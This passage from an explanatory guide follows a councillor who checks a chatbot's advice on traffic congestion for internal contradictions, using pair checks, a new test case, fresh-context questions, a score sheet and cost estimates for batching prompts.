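The councillor next tests the strong version on a case it doesn't mention. New road space fills because faster journeys attract more drivers, and this should apply however the space became free. Before sending the prompt, the councillor writes down the implied answer: "Relief at first, then other drivers take up some or all of the space."

> Suppose the city builds a tram line, leaves the ring road as it is, and doesn't charge for driving. In its first month, the tram takes 5 percent of the cars off the ring road. What will happen to traffic and rush-hour journey times on the ring road over the next ten years? If your answer affects any claim on your numbered list, rewrite that claim.

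The model gives the expected answer and also rewrites claim 4 to say that better buses would take some cars off the ring road at first, but other drivers would replace some or all of them. There was no strong reason to flag claim 4 in the pair check, because buses don't add road space. The problem appeared only once the reconciliation explained why road space fills up.

Evidence supports this prediction too. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) found that driving on interstate highways in US cities rose in proportion to total lane length, and found no evidence that public transport affected the amount of driving. A tram in a denser city might affect driving more, and it would still be useful to its passengers.

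### Returning to a fresh context

The pair check couldn't detect a conflict that needs three claims, so the councillor pastes the revised list into a new conversation:

> Here are eight claims about the same city. Can they all be true together? If not, give the smallest group that can't. [revised list]

The model finds no conflict. The councillor then asks a plain question in five separate new conversations, without mentioning the list:

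> Our city is going to widen its congested ring road from three lanes to four in each direction. What will happen to rush-hour journey times?

In four of the five replies, the model predicts an early gain that later shrinks, and in the other it predicts lasting relief. So it probably favoured the revised view before the session began. Five replies are too few for a precise estimate, though, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of replies with a shrinking gain runs from about 28 to 99 percent.

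### The score sheet

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims listed | 8 |
| Pairs checked | 28 of 28 |
| Conflicts flagged | 2 |
| Conflicts confirmed | 1 (claims 1 and 2, a tension) |
| False alarms | 1 (claims 2 and 3) |
| Response to the real conflict | Offered to change claim 1 and gave a reason |
| Response to the control challenge | Kept claims 5 and 7 and explained why |
| Claims changed | 3 of 8 (claims 1, 2 and 4) |
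| New case | Matched the answer written beforehand |
| Revised list in a fresh context | No conflict found |
| Plain question in fresh contexts | 4 of 5 replies gave the revised view |

The sheet has no line for missed conflicts because nobody has checked the 26 unflagged pairs. The list is short enough that the councillor can read those pairs in a few minutes.

### Counting the calls

Each prompt and its reply count as one call to the model.

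| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 |
| List of claims | 1 |
| Pair checks | 28 |
| Second checks | 2 |
| Real conflict and control challenge | 2 |
| Reconciliations | 1 |
| Tram line | 1 |
| Revised list | 1 |
| Plain question | 5 |
| **Total** | **42** |

Two thirds of the calls are pair checks. The councillor can batch them by giving the instructions once, numbering the pairs underneath, and adding, "Judge each pair separately. If you are unsure about a pair, call it a tension." The instruction for unsure cases follows Sami and colleagues, whose first check also kept uncertain pairs for a second check to resolve.

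The pair prompt has about 70 words of instructions and 25 words of claims, and a reply might have 40 words. The costs below use the GPT-5-mini prices listed in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026). Text the model writes costs eight times as much as text it reads.

| Pairs per prompt | Calls for pairs | Calls in session | Words sent for pairs | Words returned | Cost of pair checks |
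|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 42 | 2,660 | 1,120 | 0.39 cents |
| 7 | 4 | 18 | 980 | 1,120 | 0.33 cents |
| 28 | 1 | 15 | 770 | 1,120 | 0.32 cents |

Batching cuts the words sent by up to 71 percent but the cost by only about 16 percent, because the model still has to write 28 explanations. Pipal and colleagues saved over 80 percent with large batches, but they asked only for labels. Hidden reasoning would cost more than anything in the table, adding about six cents at 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) per pair. For someone pasting prompts by hand, the main benefit of batching is opening 4 windows instead of 28.

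Batching can also make the answers worse. Pipal and colleagues had eight models classify tweets, and six of them lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with 100 tweets in a prompt, but GPT-5-nano started to get worse at only five. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) tested batches of up to 64 questions on three Qwen3 models and found that accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain batch size. Neither study tested contradictions, so seven pairs per prompt is a cautious guess. The councillor can also add one obviously contradictory pair to each batch. If the model misses it, the batch is too big or the model is too weak.

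### When the session is not worth running

The money hardly matters, but the session could easily take an hour of the councillor's time. A single longer prompt is worth trying first:

> How should our city reduce traffic congestion? Before you answer, check whether any of your recommendations undercuts another. For each one, say how soon it would work and how long the effect would last.

A good current model may well separate the short run from the long run in its reply. If it does, the full session may add little.

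The session is also not worth the time when no decision depends on the answer, or when the answer contains only two or three claims, which anyone can compare by eye. If the model concedes the control challenge, the councillor should stop there, because its later concessions would be weak evidence. If the council is about to spend millions on the ring road, somebody should read the M25 evaluations regardless of the chatbot's score.
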